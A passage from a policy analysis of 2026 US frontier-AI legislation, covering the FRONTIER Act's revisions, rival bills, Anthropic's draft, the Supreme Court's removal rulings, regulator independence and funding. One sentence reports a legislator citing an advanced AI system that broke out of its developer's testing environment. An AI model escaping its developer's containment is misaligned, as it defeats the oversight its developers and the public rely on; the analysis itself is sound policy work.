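The Under Secretary would handle nearly all the administrative work. Within 180 days of the law's passage, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, covering the minimum content of developers' safety frameworks, the licensing of evaluators, and the kinds of changes to a model or framework that trigger new disclosures. The Under Secretary would also receive incident reports and unredacted documents, form expert panels on particular dangers, and decide which evaluators to license.

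The bill authorized no money for this office, left out the special hiring power, and kept only a narrow power to charge fees. The deadlines would start on the day the bill became law, before the office had a head or any staff.

The new office could have run despite these omissions, because Commerce could lend it staff and Congress can fund a program without a separate authorization. But its head would have had to ask the secretary and the appropriations committees for everything the office needed, which would have made it hard to refuse what the secretary wanted.

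Commerce's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote. The secretary alone could already appoint CAISI's director in June, so the July bill did not weaken the Senate's role. But the lack of Senate confirmation became more visible with the new title and more important with the new powers.

The secretary's powers were much greater in the July bill than in June. The secretary could suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

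According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

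Anthropic received neither reasons nor a hearing with the export-control letter of June 12, which came between the two versions of the bill. The July version's procedure provides both, and the bill would make it the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Given the timing, the June episode probably influenced the drafting, although the sponsors may have wanted such a power anyway. A future secretary could still avoid the hearing by saying that an order was about something else, such as exports to a foreign military.

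The bill's rules on evaluators are stricter than the June draft's in one respect and looser in another. Any large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own framework. But only a "very large" developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed evaluator to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

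The Under Secretary could only raise these thresholds. The bill directs the office to consider efficiency gains, which let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. Those gains are mostly a reason to lower the 10^26 threshold, which only Congress could do.

Two other changes drew a mixed response from the bill's critics. The sponsors narrowed preemption to state rules for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, leaving general laws and child-safety laws alone. Trahan's office described this as a bar on "new substantive obligations" but named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets, so it is unclear whether the duties those laws already impose would survive. The sponsors also dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the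 July bill still lets members of the public report incidents confidentially. Without the whistleblower protections, however, an employee could tell the Under Secretary about a danger and then lose their job for it.

### The November revision

On November 19, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new version adds a Senate-confirmed head, corrective orders and a minimum standard for state laws.

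Senate confirmation lets senators reject an unqualified nominee or extract promises from a good one. It does not stop a president from dismissing that person later, and a hostile president can also leave the post empty. The July bill includes corrective orders as an intermediate step between fining a developer and suspending its model. Without such a step, a regulator may neither fine the developer nor suspend the model.

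Making the federal rules a minimum changes the bargain most, because states can then set stricter ones. Haworth's objection to a federal ceiling is much weaker in that case. But preemption was also what the sponsors had to offer developers in return for accepting federal oversight. A company that still has to follow stricter rules in California and New York has less reason to support a federal bill.

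### Rival homes for the regulator

S. 2938, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), would put testing in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced models would have to take part in a federal evaluation program and give the program what it needed, and could not deploy a model otherwise. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

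On technical grounds, the Department of Energy is an obvious candidate to oversee frontier AI, because it runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers, staff with security clearances and long experience with nuclear weapons. But it has less experience supervising companies that sell software to the public.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, chose the National Security Agency (NSA) as the oversight body. The NSA's director already sets the threshold for Trump's voluntary testing scheme. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it would be judging tools it might want to use. Its secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to check whether it treated developers equally.

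A substitute text for H.R. 9363, dated June 22 and published by the House Science Committee (2026), is another version of the Commerce option. It would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, with the same initials as CAISI, in the same numbered section of the same 2020 statute that the Obernolte-Trahan draft used. The commerce secretary would set up the center through an Under Secretary for Standards and Innovation. The official who now runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI, has nearly the same title.

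In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. So by the autumn, even legislators who agreed that someone should do the work had not agreed on which department.

### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill showed the kind of process the company had in mind in June, when it called for a statute on blocking unsafe releases.

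The Commerce Department would be in charge but could not block a model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, that the model was dangerous. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

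These details come from a hostile but specific account, Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim still thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

Other critics objected to particular clauses. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, pointed out that the draft required the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of releasing it. He also thought the draft would make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that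 promotes independent AI audits, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

Anthropic answered only some of these complaints. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that future proposals would address some of the others.

The court petition is more defensible than its critics allow. A judge with a secure job is harder to use against a disfavored company than a cabinet secretary is. Courts in other fields also issue emergency orders within days, sometimes hours. But a judge has no staff who can test a model, and under this draft would not have to defer to people who can. In a close case, the developer would usually know far more than anyone else in the courtroom.

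The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. That is plausible after June, but it can't be the whole explanation. Two years earlier, when Anthropic had no quarrel with Washington, it had asked California to drop the Frontier Model Division and limit action before harm occurs. The company has for some time favored disclosure and been wary of a regulator with wide discretion.

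The table compares the four designs whose differences matter most here. It uses the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Who would run it | How the government could stop a model | Outside evaluators | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | CAISI, in Commerce, under a director the secretary picks | No emergency orders; the attorney general can ask a court to enforce the transparency rules | CAISI licenses them | Three-year override of state laws on AI development |
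| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce whom the secretary picks | The secretary can suspend it for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 | The Under Secretary licenses them; only very large developers must hire one | Override of state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal | Department of Energy | A developer cannot deploy without joining the testing program | The department runs the program | No override |
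| Anthropic's draft | Commerce | Commerce must persuade a federal court | They certify themselves | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, plus a bar on states suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

Only the two versions of the Obernolte-Trahan bill let the government choose who may evaluate a developer. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closest to requiring a license, because a developer would have to be in the program before deployment rather than wait to see whether the government objected.

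### Does coalition bargaining explain the changes?

The sponsors' statements fit Moe's account of a bill shaped by the search for votes. In a statement archived by Capitol Releases, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the July bill imperfect and said Congress needed one that "can actually pass". When Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, endorsed the bill, Trahan spoke of working to "broaden the coalition". She said she had taken the group's criticisms of the June draft seriously, according to another release on the same site.

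Some of the July changes do look like attempts to win support. In a third Capitol Releases document, Purser, who had disliked the June draft, praised the narrower preemption and the strong auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants tighter AI rules, also saw an improvement, though it still objected to preemption and the lack of whistleblower protections (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). These concessions went to people who wanted more oversight, and they made the bill stronger. Moe's account is mostly about concessions to opponents that weaken a regulator.

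It is much harder to say who gained from removing the money and hiring power. A company that wanted weak oversight would like an office with no staff, but it would surely have fought harder against the power to suspend its models, which the sponsors added in the same revision. Opponents of regulation were therefore probably not dictating the terms.

Committee politics may better explain what the July bill leaves out. The House Science Committee oversees NIST, and in June it had its own text for putting a Commerce AI center into law. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on an Energy and Commerce subcommittee, though neither has a leadership role on the full committee, as the privacy association IAPP noted in *A view from DC*. By taking CAISI out of their bill, they could leave the law establishing it to the Science Committee and keep the regulatory duties for Energy and Commerce. The committee receiving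 the annual reports changed accordingly. In June, CAISI's director would have reported to the House Science Committee, while the July bill has congressional auditors report to Energy and Commerce on the market for evaluators.

That explanation also has problems. The House still sent H.R. 9925 to both committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Obernolte also chairs a Science subcommittee, so he had less reason than most members to cut that committee out. If H.R. 9363 was meant to supply the staff, the July bill should have connected its Under Secretary to the Science Committee's center, but it did not.

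The July bill shows clear signs of haste. It numbers its definitions, but later sections refer to them by letter, so the rule on thresholds cites "subsection (l)" of a section that has no such subsection. The drafters apparently renumbered the list and forgot to update the references. They could easily have left out a founding section for the bill's main office by accident too. But the June draft already had a founding section, with funding and hiring rules, which the sponsors could have copied and renamed in an afternoon.

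The most likely explanation combines the last two. The sponsors moved the work away from CAISI, perhaps for jurisdictional reasons, and neglected to rebuild the office around the new post. The November version supports this a little, since it fixed the most obvious gap, the appointment. The July omissions were probably an oversight if the full text also restores the money and hiring power, but deliberate if it leaves them out again after months of criticism.

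Much of the variety among the rival bills comes from honest disagreement about which risks matter most. Legislators who worry mostly about hacking will look to the NSA, and those who worry about weapons will look to the national laboratories. But departments and committees also gain from winning the job, and members of Congress often sincerely believe that their own committee should be in charge.

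Coalition theory best explains what happened on preemption and in the states. California dropped its division when critics asked for its removal. The sponsors of the federal override narrowed it as they sought support from consumer and safety groups, and Trahan proposed a floor only after her party had won an election. But events were also changing opinion that summer and autumn. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the July bill by citing an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. In November the votes had changed and the danger looked worse, and either can lead a legislator to ask for more.

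### The bills' prospects

None of these federal bills has become law. In mid-September LegiScan still listed H.R. 9925 as pending in Energy and Commerce. That month Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for immediate action (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed for a vote on their bill. Speaker Mike Johnson, however, signaled that the House would not act before the election and warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. The same article notes that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

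Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will have to go through the committees again. Members could use the restart to settle which committee is responsible for the regulator. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, privately urged his party's leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won back the House, according to Solender. Select committees often can only hold hearings and write reports. Unless the House gave this one the power to send bills to the floor, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee would still have to agree on which of them oversees the regulator.

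After the election, a bill will still need Republican votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and Trump can veto it. Trahan's floor for state law and any money for the Under Secretary will have to survive negotiations with Republicans.

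## Can a regulator be made independent of the president, and does independence help?

The November version of the FRONTIER Act would require the Senate to confirm the head of the new AI office, but the president could dismiss that person at any time. Until June 2026, Congress's standard way to prevent this was to put a commission in charge and let the president remove its members only for stated causes. The Supreme Court has struck down that protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on grounds that apply to almost any agency that enforces the law. Congress still has other ways to limit the president's control, but most are weaker.

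### How Congress has kept presidents at a distance

Removal protection stops a president from firing an official over an unwelcome decision, or from changing the decision by threatening to. Congress has usually combined it with other devices:

- Fixed terms let officials stay on after the president who appointed them has left. If the terms end in different years, a new president cannot replace the whole leadership at once.
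- A board of several members prevents one appointee from changing policy alone.
- A party-balance rule, typically no more than three members of five from one party, keeps a president from filling every seat with allies. The minority members lose most contested votes, but they see what the agency is doing and can object in public. Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* credits them with significant influence even when they lose.
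- Independent power to litigate lets an agency bring and defend its own cases. Otherwise it depends on the Justice Department, whose head the president appoints.
- Most agencies must clear their budget requests with the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and send important rules to its regulatory office, OIRA, before publishing them. An exemption keeps White House staff from delaying or rewriting a rule in private.

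The Government Publishing Office's *Sourcebook of United States Executive Agencies* lists most of these as protection from the president, but groups self-funding separately because it mainly protects an agency from Congress.

Agencies have these devices in many combinations, so independence is a matter of degree. To measure it, the political scientist Jennifer Selin recorded 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies in *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015). Because independence can't be observed directly, she used a statistical model to estimate it from these features, much as an examiner estimates ability from many answers. Each agency gets two scores, and it can score high on one and low on the other. The first reflects limits on who may run the agency, such as fixed terms and party balance. The second reflects limits on how far politicians can review its policies.

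The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, shows why testing for removal protection alone would mislead. Its statute has never said that the president needs a reason to fire a commissioner. Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, names it as one of seven such agencies in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission*. Yet presidents treated the SEC as independent for decades. Selin's scores capture more of the SEC's design than that test would, but they measure structure, and some of the agency's independence came from custom.

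### Humphrey's Executor and its decline

The Constitution describes how presidents appoint senior officials, but the only process it describes for removing them is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before a president fired a postmaster. The Court seemed to reverse course nine years later in a case about William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired him two years into a seven-year term without citing a cause the statute recognized. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary.

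In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for the executor, reasoning that the FTC did not really exercise executive power. It helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and the courts by hearing cases. Congress could therefore limit the president's power to remove the FTC's commissioners. Within weeks the House added removal protection to the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board, and Congress went on to create dozens of similar agencies.

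The Court began narrowing the precedent in 2010, when it struck down a double layer of protection at the board that oversees company auditors. Only the SEC could remove the board's members, and only for cause. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from removal at will. Commissions kept their protection, but the Court no longer accepted the reason for it, which was that the FTC had not exercised executive power in 1935.

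### Presidential control in 2025

On February 18, 2025, before the Court had settled the matter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order expanded political review, the second of Selin's dimensions. It required independent agencies to send significant rules to OIRA before publication. OMB would adjust their spending, activity by activity, to fit the president's priorities, and could forbid spending on some activities where the law allowed. The president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law would bind every employee, including in court, which made an agency's power to conduct its own litigation much less valuable. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its supervision of banks.

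He also began dismissing commissioners. In May 2025 he fired the three Democrats at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), despite the removal protection that consumer advocates had won for its members. A lower court reinstated them, but in July the Supreme Court let the dismissals stand while the case continued. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the Court had "all but overturned" *Humphrey's Executor*, according to PBS's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire 3 Democratic Consumer Product Safety commissioners*.

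One of the two remaining Republicans then resigned, leaving Peter Feldman as the only member. The statute normally requires two members for a quorum, but the commission had delegated its full authority to him, and he continued to issue safety standards and settle cases. In *Dismantling Independence*, written for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, Piper reports that the commission also changed its cost-benefit method in a way that puts a lower value on children's lives.

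The CPSC's case was typical. By Piper's count, Trump fired or tried to fire 20 members of boards whose statutes protected them in just over a year. Nine of the 23 full-time boards with party-balance rules had no member from the opposition. The Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

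Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution's first words on the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. He reasoned that a president cannot execute the laws alone, so Congress creates officers to help. Voters can hold the president responsible for those officers only if the president can remove them, so, he concluded, Congress may not restrict removal. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress set up the first departments.

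The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and decides cases against them, and sues in federal court for penalties that can run into billions of dollars. The Court called all of these powers executive and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

A frontier AI regulator would need much the same powers, and the July FRONTIER Act would give them to Commerce officials. Moving those powers to a commission would not entitle its members to protection from removal by the president.

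The one clear exception so far is *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, in which the Court upheld removal protection for governors of the Federal Reserve. The president had to give Governor Lisa Cook notice and a chance to respond before removing her. The majority relied on the historical example of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which had also managed the currency at some distance from presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era models when other officials claim protection. Courts are unlikely to find such a model for an AI regulator.

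*Slaughter* also left some room for bodies that exercise no executive power. Roberts distinguished the power to sue from powers of an "investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. A center that tested models and reported the results, but could not punish anyone, might therefore be allowed leaders whom the president cannot fire at will, though this is far from certain. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, among the agencies now likely to lose their independence.

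In *Slaughter*, the Court did not decide how far Congress may protect lower officials from removal when a department head appoints them. The July bill's Under Secretary, whom the commerce secretary would pick, falls into that group. But the Court had earlier described the exception for such officials as covering those with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An Under Secretary who writes national rules for frontier developers would have trouble qualifying.

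### What Congress can still use

| Device | Strength after *Slaughter* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection | None for a regulator with rulemaking or enforcement powers | May survive for purely investigative bodies |
| Fixed terms ending in different years | Weak | The president can end a term early |
| Party balance | Weak | The president can leave the opposition's seats empty |
| Quorum set at a fixed number | Moderate | A president who wants the agency stopped can stop it |
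| Votes that need more than a bare majority | Moderate | Genuine emergencies need the extra votes too |
| Senate confirmation | Moderate when the other party holds the Senate | The Senate cannot prevent a later dismissal |
| Separate lawyers and exemption from White House review | Weak | The president can fire a head who refuses instructions |
| Written reasons and court review | Strong | Cases take time, and courts may defer on security |

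Quorum rules now matter more than they used to. Some statutes require a fixed number of members, such as three of five, before a commission can act. Others require only a majority of those in office, so a sole remaining member can act alone. Kelliher points out that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, designed for five members, has had only one for more than a year. Under a fixed quorum, a president who fires the opposition's members may be left with an agency that cannot act. The CPSC's experience suggests that Congress should also forbid a shrinking board from delegating its powers to one member.

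Voting rules work in a similar way. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress could require a supermajority, which would give the minority party a say on a balanced commission. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to keep a model off the market for more than 45 days. A president who wanted to punish a disliked developer this way would need a vote from outside the president's party. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not extend any suspension.

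But a president who opposes AI regulation would welcome that result. These rules protect companies against misuse of the agency much better than they protect the public against neglect. The same rule lets two members block the extension of a badly needed suspension.

Party-balance rules are easier to evade. Statutes generally limit how many members may come from one party but don't reserve seats for the other, so a president can appoint loyal independents or leave seats empty. A second article in the Yale Journal on Regulation predicts that the Supreme Court would let the president ignore the SEC's party-balance rule. Kelliher expects challenges to fixed quorums and expert qualifications as well. A Senate controlled by the opposing party could help by refusing to confirm the president's nominees unless the president also nominated its preferred candidates.

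Courts are the strongest remaining check, since a president cannot fire a federal judge. They can still require a commission full of loyalists to stay within its statute and justify its decisions with evidence in the record, which protects developers from unfounded orders. Courts do much less for people who want the regulator to act, because judges rarely tell an agency how to spend its enforcement budget.

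### Do independent regulators do better work?

Economists have tested independence most thoroughly on central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation a year. Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent ones, averaged about 8 percent. Alesina and Summers found no sign that countries with independent banks had slower growth or higher unemployment.

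Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti studied 72 countries and found that central banks' legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governments replaced the central bank's governor predicted inflation better. Adam Posen argued that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both an independent central bank and low inflation, so legal independence may do less to lower inflation than it appears to.

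A study of European telephone regulators is closer to the problem with AI. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman compared the fees that former state monopolies charged rivals for connecting calls between 1997 and 2003 in the 15 countries then in the European Union. The fees were higher where the government still owned part of the monopoly, which suggests that governments favored their own companies. This effect was smaller where the regulator was more independent.

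John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001 and found that the countries built more electricity-generating capacity per person when they had better regulatory institutions. But their measure of those institutions combined the regulator's autonomy with its legal basis, funding and freedom over pay, so autonomy may not have been what helped.

American evidence is thinner. David Lewis found that in the George W. Bush administration's own ratings, federal programs run by political appointees scored lower than those run by career officials, partly because the appointees had less experience in the bureau and left sooner. This is better evidence about expertise and turnover than about freedom from the president. Kelliher says that the Environmental Protection Agency, under a single administrator, loses in court more often than FERC did as an independent commission.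 He thinks FERC decided more on the merits. But he gives no figures and used to run FERC, and the two agencies face different laws and opponents.

None of this carries over easily to frontier AI. The public can judge a central bank by monthly inflation figures, but an AI regulator's main success would be preventing a disaster, which is harder to see. Central bank independence is also meant to remove a well-understood temptation for politicians, which is to cut interest rates before an election. The comparable temptation with AI is to favor some developers over others. The telephone study gives some reason to think independence helps with that, but no reason to expect better model tests or faster decisions.

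### The case for presidential control

Supporters of presidential control think voters should be able to punish somebody for bad regulation. If a commission whose members are protected from removal blocks a useful model or misses a dangerous one, the president can blame the commission, and voters cannot remove it. Roberts also argued that agencies insulated from the president remain exposed to influence from Congress, which controls their funding. He quoted Elena Kagan, who joined the dissent in 2026, making the same point in a 2001 article.

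The argument is stronger for AI because decisions about frontier models affect defense, intelligence and negotiations with China. A commission could suspend a model the armed forces were using, or contradict an agreement the president had just made with a foreign government.

Sotomayor replied that presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could remove a commissioner for neglect, and the agency's priorities changed from one administration to the next. Elections are also a blunt check on individual decisions. Few people will choose a president based on how the government treats one AI company, and they cannot judge that treatment if the government keeps it secret. Trump could fire Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at will, yet the public got no explanation when Lutnick signed the export-control letter to Anthropic in June.

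Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation but could then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution from a third. To address this, he would return lawmaking to Congress and private disputes to the courts. For frontier AI, Congress would then have to write more of the technical standards into the statute, where they would become outdated.

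Boards also fail in ways that single administrators do not. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. The board lost its quorum without any firings, because members left or their terms ran out and the Senate did not confirm replacements. Congress can reduce the risk by letting members stay until successors arrive or by setting a low quorum, although a low quorum would again allow a one-member commission.

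The last objection is that independence can entrench an agency that industry has captured. In 1952 the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that the Interstate Commerce Commission's separation from the president had left it with few political allies, so it relied on the railroads for support. A president who wanted to change the commission's policy had to wait for commissioners' terms to expire.

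Frontier developers have the money to build influence with a commission over many years, but they can also lobby the White House, where they may need to persuade only one person. Since *Slaughter*, a president can remove a captured board on the first day in office, so entrenchment is a weaker objection than it was. The ruling has also increased the danger that a president will use the agency against opponents.

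### An AI agency outside Commerce

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, applies the older approach to AI. It proposes moving the government's AI institute out of the Commerce Department and making it an independent regulator. Several commissioners with overlapping terms would lead the agency, and no party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. The agency would license training runs above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in most of the bills, and an expert board within it could order dangerous models shut down.

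ControlAI modeled the commission on the SEC, which was one of nine party-balanced boards that had no opposition members when Piper counted. A president could now leave the AI commission without opposition members in its first week, and would then control a regulator with the power to license every frontier developer. People who proposed such an agency because they distrusted presidents would have reason to reconsider how much power to give it.

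Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, concludes that formal independence no longer gives Congress a reason to prefer one agency over another. He would choose an agency for its expertise and fit, and thinks a new one would be the hardest to get through Congress and might take years to set up. He would build the supervisor around CAISI, inside the Commerce Department, and rely on a private board that the president cannot dismiss to provide independence.

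Placing the regulator outside the Commerce Department no longer does much to protect it from the president. Even if the president could fire every member, though, a commission would still differ from a single Under Secretary, because several Senate-confirmed members would have to agree before the agency acted. A president who wanted to overrule them might have to fire them publicly, which is politically harder than quietly phoning one official. Congress can get these benefits while keeping the regulator inside a department. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, for example, is part of the Department of Energy.

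ControlAI concedes in a footnote that moving the regulator out of the Commerce Department has a wide range of drawbacks as well as benefits. A five-member commission would probably act more slowly than a single official in an emergency. The July FRONTIER Act separates 45-day provisional suspensions from longer ones, so one way to limit the delay would be to let one official issue provisional suspensions alone and have the commission vote on longer ones.

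Congress could also assign model testing to an office that reports to it and has no power to punish developers. The office's leaders would have the best remaining claim to protection from removal by the president. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, already works this way. Its head serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot remove him. An enforcement official who suspended one company's model but spared an equally dangerous one would then have to explain test results that the White House did not control. Developers might refuse to hand over unreleased models, however, and a court could view a power to compel them as executive.

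## Who should pay for the regulator?

Cutting a regulator's funding can do as much damage as firing its head, and it attracts less notice because a president has to fire the head in public. People outside the White House can also cut funding. The enabling statute determines who has that power by specifying where the money comes from and, separately, who decides the amount.

### Four sources of money

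If an annual appropriation funds the regulator, taxpayers pay and Congress decides how much. The Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) explains that legislators can also use the spending bill to require or forbid particular activities, including writing a rule. This lets elected officials correct a badly run agency without amending its founding law. It also gives great influence to the few members on the relevant appropriations subcommittee, and companies know which members to lobby. If Congress misses its funding deadline, much of the agency's work stops, as happened across the government for 43 days in the fall of 2025.

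A company pays a fee for service when it wants something from the agency, such as a decision on a new drug. Fee income rises with the workload, but the agency then depends on the companies that pay it. If testing is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its results can skip the next test and avoid the fee. If testing is compulsory, developers will still expect something for their money, usually speed.

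Every company in the industry must pay an assessment, whether or not it has asked the regulator for anything. Because no company can withhold its share, companies have less leverage over the regulator, unless they can move to another one.

Congress can also order a protected transfer, which sends the agency money from a fund outside the yearly budget process for as long as the law stands. Appropriators then lose most of their leverage over the agency. If the agency's head has to request the transfer, much of that leverage passes to whoever controls the head.

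### Fannie Mae and its regulator

Congress chartered Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy mortgages from lenders so that lenders could make more loans. From 1992 to 2008, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) supervised both companies, and its funding combined two of these sources. The companies paid its costs through an assessment, but only "to the extent appropriated", according to a budget document from HUD, the housing department that contained OFHEO. Congress therefore had to approve the spending each year. OFHEO (2008) noted that other federal financial regulators did not have this limit. Because the companies were paying anyway, the yearly vote saved taxpayers nothing, but it gave the companies another way to fight their regulator.

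In 2006, OFHEO reported that while it was investigating Fannie Mae's accounting, the company's senior managers had told its lobbyists to seek a clause cutting OFHEO's appropriation until the agency's director was replaced. The lobbyists were also told to get Congress to request an investigation of OFHEO. According to *Fannie, Bond Lobbied on Investigation* (2006), they worked with the staff of Senator Kit Bond, who chaired the subcommittee that handled the housing department's budget. OFHEO was describing its own opponents, so it was not a neutral source.

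Appropriators also tried to direct how the agency spent its money. The Senate's bill gave OFHEO an extra $7.5 million for the accounting investigations but reserved 60 percent of its whole budget for licensed auditors and audit support, according to National Mortgage News' *OFHEO Questions Funding Restrictions*. The restriction may have been well meant, since accounting cases need auditors, but it left the director less money to hire anyone else. OFHEO's spokeswoman said it could hurt the agency's work.

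None of this stopped the investigation, and in 2006 Fannie Mae agreed to pay a $400 million penalty. Two years later Congress replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which sets its own assessments. In its first budget, the agency raised the amount for supervising Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac by 14.8 percent, to $75.8 million (FHFA, 2008). The next year it raised its total budget by another 15 percent and charged the two companies an additional $10.4 million (FHFA, 2009).

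The new agency could clearly raise money faster. It is hard to tell whether that made it a better supervisor, because Congress strengthened its powers in the same law, and in September 2008 the agency took control of both companies as they were failing. Since then, it has collected assessments from companies it runs.

FHFA sets its own budget, but that did not protect it from the president, either. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that a president can fire the agency's director at will. In 2025 the director, Bill Pulte, sent the Justice Department accusations of mortgage fraud against several of President Trump's opponents and against Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve. All of them denied wrongdoing. Legislators who thought Pulte was misusing the agency could not withhold its annual appropriation, because it does not receive one.

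### The CFPB's protected transfer

The founders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tried to protect its funding from a hostile Congress. Under the 2010 statute, the director asks the Federal Reserve for whatever is "reasonably necessary", up to a cap. From fiscal year 2013, the cap was 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for employment costs. It reached $823 million for fiscal year 2025.

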